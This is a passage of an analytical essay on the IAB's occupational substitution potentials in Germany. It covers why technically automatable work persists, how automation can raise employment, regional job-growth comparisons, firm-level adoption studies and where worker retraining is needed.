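A high substitution potential means that machines could do most of an occupation's core tasks, not that employers will use them to do so. In the abstract of the 2021 brief, Dengler and Matthes expect people to keep doing a task where human work is cheaper, more flexible or of better quality, or where there are legal or ethical obstacles to automating it. Buch and Stöckmann add that people may value human work more. They warn against drawing conclusions from the potentials about how employment in an occupation will develop.

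### Why people keep tasks that machines could do

Cost can keep people in jobs that machines could do. Window cleaners, for example, have a substitution potential of 100 percent. A robot may well pay for itself on a glass office tower, but not at a small shop whose windows a person can clean in ten minutes.

Warehouse helpers have a substitution potential of 83.5 percent, but they can be more flexible than machines. The same person can unload a lorry in the morning, pack parcels in the afternoon and stay at home when orders are low. An employer might need a different machine for each task and would have to pay for all of them even in quiet weeks.

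Skilled bakers and confectioners have a substitution potential of 82.7 percent. Factories have long made bread with very little human work, yet some customers pay more for a loaf from a craft bakery because they think it tastes better or because they like knowing who made it.

The law can keep people in jobs that machines could do. The IAB's coders decided in 2016 that a machine could fly an aircraft, but aviation rules still require pilots on board passenger planes. Ethical objections are strongest where software makes decisions about people. A program may be able to process a benefit or loan application from start to finish, but many applicants would still want a person to be responsible for a refusal. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone.

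Another obstacle, which Kuhn and Seibert (2025) mention in *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt*, is that the changeover may be too complex. A firm that wants to automate its correspondence may first have to reorganise its files, connect old software and retrain its staff.

These obstacles can disappear quickly. Working from home was technically possible long before 2020, but many employers allowed it only when the pandemic left them little choice. Buch and Stöckmann also list digital signatures, telemedicine and automated lending among the technologies that spread faster in the pandemic. The pandemic slowed other projects because firms either could not tell whether an investment would pay off or needed the money to avoid insolvency. In both cases, the employers' situation changed while the technology stayed much the same.

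### How automation can add jobs to an occupation

Even when an employer does automate a task, the number of jobs in the occupation may rise, as Kropp and colleagues describe. Machines take over some tasks, so each employee produces more. The product becomes cheaper to make, and if the firm lowers its price, customers buy more. If they buy enough, the firm has to add more workers for the remaining tasks than it saved on the automated ones.

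Automation can increase employment if lower prices raise sales enough. Suppose metalworkers need ten hours to make a railing, and new machines reduce this to eight. They must then sell 25 percent more railings to keep the same number of working hours. If wages make up half the cost of a railing and the machines cost almost nothing, the price can fall by 10 percent. Employment therefore grows only if a 10 percent price cut raises sales by more than 25 percent. That is a strong reaction, and few people would buy a second railing because the price fell. If wages made up the entire cost, the price could fall by 20 percent, and the same increase in sales would be easier to reach.

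The argument fails when customers already have as much of the product as they want, or when the firm keeps the savings as profit instead of lowering its price. It also fails when machines can do all the work. If a film studio accepts synthetic voices, cheaper dubbing may lead to more dubbed films without any additional work for dubbing actors. A single firm can also grow by taking customers from its competitors, but this doesn't increase employment in the occupation as a whole.

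Kropp and colleagues expect that automation can also improve the jobs that remain, since more responsible or complex tasks may replace routine ones, and higher productivity should lead to higher pay. But they warn that inequality may grow if companies keep the gains while the public pays for retraining and digital infrastructure.

In warehouse work, rising demand may have outweighed the effect of automation. The number of skilled warehouse specialists grew much faster than total employment despite their high substitution potential. In Saxony-Anhalt, the number of warehouse helpers rose by 2,400 between 2013 and 2019, although their substitution potential was already 66 percent in 2013. Online shopping is a likely reason, but it would have increased the demand for warehouse work even without better machines, so the example shows only that an occupation with high substitution potential can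 grow rapidly.

### Did highly substitutable occupations grow more slowly?

Jobs in occupations with a high substitution potential did disappear in Berlin and Brandenburg. Jost and Seibert sorted occupations by their 2019 potential and compared the number of employees at the end of 2012 with the number at the end of 2020.

| Substitution potential in 2019 | Berlin, 2012–2020 | Brandenburg, 2012–2020 |
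|---|---|---|
| High (above 70%) | +11.5% | +5.5% |
| Medium (above 30 to 70%) | +28.7% | +10.0% |
| Low (0 to 30%) | +47.4% | +23.7% |

All three groups grew overall in both states, so there was no general loss of jobs in highly substitutable occupations. However, Brandenburg's high-potential group began to shrink in 2019, before the pandemic, and Berlin's shrank slightly in 2020.

Jost and Seibert take the slower growth as a sign that technology enters these occupations faster and reduces the need for staff by taking over individual tasks. This is plausible, but the comparison can't show it, partly because of how they form the groups. An occupation that the IAB first rated as highly substitutable in 2019 counts as "high" for the whole period from 2012. Skilled office and secretarial workers, who make up 24 percent of Berlin's high group, are included because their rating changed at the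 very end of the period. If computers could not fully handle correspondence before then, as the earlier ratings imply, their ability to do so cannot have slowed the occupation's growth in 2014.

Judging from its growth rate, Berlin's high group had roughly 310,000 members in 2012. By the 2013 ratings, only about 103,000 people in the city worked in highly substitutable occupations. The problem therefore affects around two-thirds of the 2012 group, who were in occupations that the IAB did not consider highly substitutable at the time. An error in the other direction is also possible, since an occupation that has already lost its automated tasks may end up in the low group.

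Employment also depends on factors other than substitution potential. Childcare, the largest low-potential occupation in both states, grew while Germany was expanding public nurseries and had just given parents a legal right to a place for children from the age of one. Nursing and elderly care are also large occupations, and an ageing population needs more of both. These occupations would probably have grown faster than office work even without advances in computing. The regional economy matters too. Berlin's high-potential group grew by 11.5 percent, slightly faster than Brandenburg's medium-potential group.

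Kropp and colleagues avoid the problem of late ratings in their report on Saxony-Anhalt. They compared the 2013 potentials with how many employees each occupation gained or lost by 2019, leaving out occupations with fewer than 100 employees in the state. Most occupations changed little. Highly substitutable occupations tended to grow less or shrink more, and this trend is statistically significant. But many occupations are far from the trend line, and other influences clearly mattered more.

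One of those influences is which workers the statistics count. The number of secondary school teachers fell in Saxony-Anhalt despite their low potential, possibly because more of them became civil servants, whom the figures don't count. Metal construction workers, who have a high potential, had the largest losses of any occupation, but Kropp and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether technology was responsible.

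The IAB's regional reports disagree about how strongly substitutability is linked to employment. The summary of the Saxony-Anhalt report states that substitutability has hardly any influence on employment there, unlike in Germany as a whole, but its main text and conclusion describe the link as weak in both the state and the country. Buch and Stöckmann cite the same national analysis from 2020 and call the link "close". The safest interpretation is that highly substitutable occupations grow more slowly on average, but that a particular occupation's substitution potential is a poor predictor of its future. Kropp and colleagues conclude that jobs in highly substitutable occupations have not been at special risk so far.

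More recent figures do little to change this conclusion. According to the Federal Employment Agency's statistics, about 36 percent of employees worked in highly substitutable occupations in 2024, compared with 38 percent in 2022. The IAB published no new ratings in between, so the drop may mean that some employment moved to other occupations. But it could also come from small differences in how the two figures group occupations, and two years is a short time.

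### What happens to workers when firms adopt new technology?

The IAB's measure has no information on which employers use the technology, so comparing occupations can't show what automation does. For *How do workers adjust when firms adopt new technologies?* (2021), Sabrina Genz, Britta Matthes and three co-authors therefore surveyed German firms about the digital technologies they had introduced, including AI, augmented reality and 3D printing. They linked the answers to social security records so they could follow individual workers and compare those at firms that had adopted the technologies with those at other firms.

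The workers at adopting firms did better on the whole. Depending on the technology, they had more stable employment, faster wage growth or higher total earnings. The benefits came mainly from technologies used by service companies rather than manufacturers, and IT experts who did analytical work gained most.

This is better evidence than the growth rates of occupations, but it doesn't show that technology is harmless to employment overall. Firms that adopt new technology gain an advantage over their competitors. They tend to hire more people, especially qualified ones, while firms with older technology tend to lose jobs. The difference between the two kinds of firm therefore includes the jobs competitors lost as well as those the adopters gained. The technologies in the study also predate the generative AI that raised many substitution potentials in the 2022 round.

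Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) and its partners have for decades surveyed employees about the tasks they do at work. Among West German men, routine tasks fell from 37.7 percent of all tasks in 1985 to 29.9 percent in 2006. Only 2.0 percentage points of this decline came from movement into less routine occupations. The other 5.8 points came from changes in the work people did within their occupations. Between 2012 and 2018, the share fell by another 2.6 points, and movement between occupations accounted for slightly more than half of that decline.

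"Routine" here has its older meaning, so these shares are not comparable with the IAB's potentials. They can still be used to compare occupations that started with a lot of routine work and then developed differently. Accounting and clerical occupations moved strongly towards analysis, planning and advice. Between 1985 and 2010, their wages grew by about 26 percent more than wages in manual occupations with little routine work, such as repair and cleaning. In occupations whose tasks hardly changed, including plastics processing and industrial mechanics, the difference was between minus 1 and plus 5 percent.

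Employment followed a similar pattern, with jobs disappearing less often where the work itself changed. The number of men working full-time fell clearly across all occupations with much routine work. It rose slightly in the routine occupations that changed most and fell in those that hardly changed. The wage and employment figures cover only full-time West German men and stop in 2010, so they can't be used to predict whether AI will leave office workers with as many new tasks to move into. AI can now do some of the analysis and planning that helped clerks last time.

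IAB projections that compare a future with AI to one without it also do not follow the ranking by substitution potential. In these projections, AI raises the demand for labour at IT and information service companies, mainly because of new business models, even though IT and science services had the largest increase in potential of any segment in 2022. The largest AI-related decline is in business services. By skill level, the biggest reduction is among specialists in the medium term and among experts in the long term, although experts have the lowest potential of the four levels. Helpers and skilled workers are less affected. The assumptions about IT may prove too optimistic, but the IAB evidently does not treat the potentials as a forecast of job losses.

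### What the task lists leave out

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, consider warnings of mass unemployment greatly exaggerated. Among their reasons are that people often overestimate what technology can automate and that firms are far from using all the automation that is possible. In the IAB's next brief, Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus similarly observe that firms cannot always fully exploit substitution potentials, and they advise against expecting too much from automation as a remedy for labour shortages.

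Some researchers who study work inside firms object to the approach more fundamentally. Giering (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeit*, notes that economic perspectives, often in the form of employment forecasts, dominate the discussion of AI at work, and contrasts these forecasts with the reality in firms. The critics mainly argue that managers and employees, not the technology, decide how people and machines divide the work, and that they can make different decisions with the same equipment. For example, one bank may use lending software to halve its number of clerks while another keeps its clerks and has them spend more time advising customers, but the IAB's rating is the same for both.

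The iwd's point that someone has to combine the separate tasks applies to office work too. An experienced office worker may notice that a routine letter should not go out because the customer has just complained. If software writes the letters, someone may still have to catch such cases, and this may take up more of the day than before.

This criticism is convincing against reading the 34 percent as a forecast, but less so against the measure itself, which the IAB presents as a statement about technical feasibility. Studies of individual firms can explain why two banks make different choices, but they can't easily cover 33.5 million employees. The potentials can at least indicate where firms are likely to face such choices.

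### Where retraining is needed

The IAB's researchers see the figures mainly as a guide to where work is likely to change. Kuhn and Seibert call a high potential an indicator of change in the world of work, because automation removes some tasks while new tasks and occupations appear. Jost and Seibert expect tasks to change faster in highly substitutable occupations than in others, and conclude that workers in highly substitutable occupations need training throughout their careers. Buch and Stöckmann suggest considering how fast a potential is rising as well as how high it is.

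Kropp and colleagues can say quite precisely what the training for metal construction workers might cover. The Job-Futuromat lists laser scanners that measure workpieces, apps for recording dimensions at a customer's home, glasses that display technical drawings, and robot arms that work alongside people. For many other occupations, the substitution potential shows only that much of the current work can be automated, not what people should learn instead. It is also a poor guide to training needs in occupations such as nursing, where technology may change the work considerably without fully replacing any task.

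In a statement to a parliamentary commission on vocational training, the IAB (2019) stressed that digital technology can replace labour but can also raise productivity and help more people take part in working life. It recommended reducing the number of occupations in Germany's dual training system, which combines work in a company with vocational school, because very specialised occupations carry higher employment risks. A broader apprenticeship would presumably make it easier for workers to move to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs.

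The employees most likely to need training get less of it. In the 2011/12 wave of the National Educational Panel Study, a long-running German survey, about 27 percent of employees with a high share of routine tasks had taken part in training within a year, compared with 41 percent of those with a lower share. Among West German men in routine-heavy occupations, training rates barely differed between occupations at the end of the 1980s, but then rose much more in those that took on more analytical work. Training may have made that change possible, or employers may have trained people because the work was changing anyway. Either way, a high substitution potential is a reason to offer training early, while employees still have a job in which to use it.
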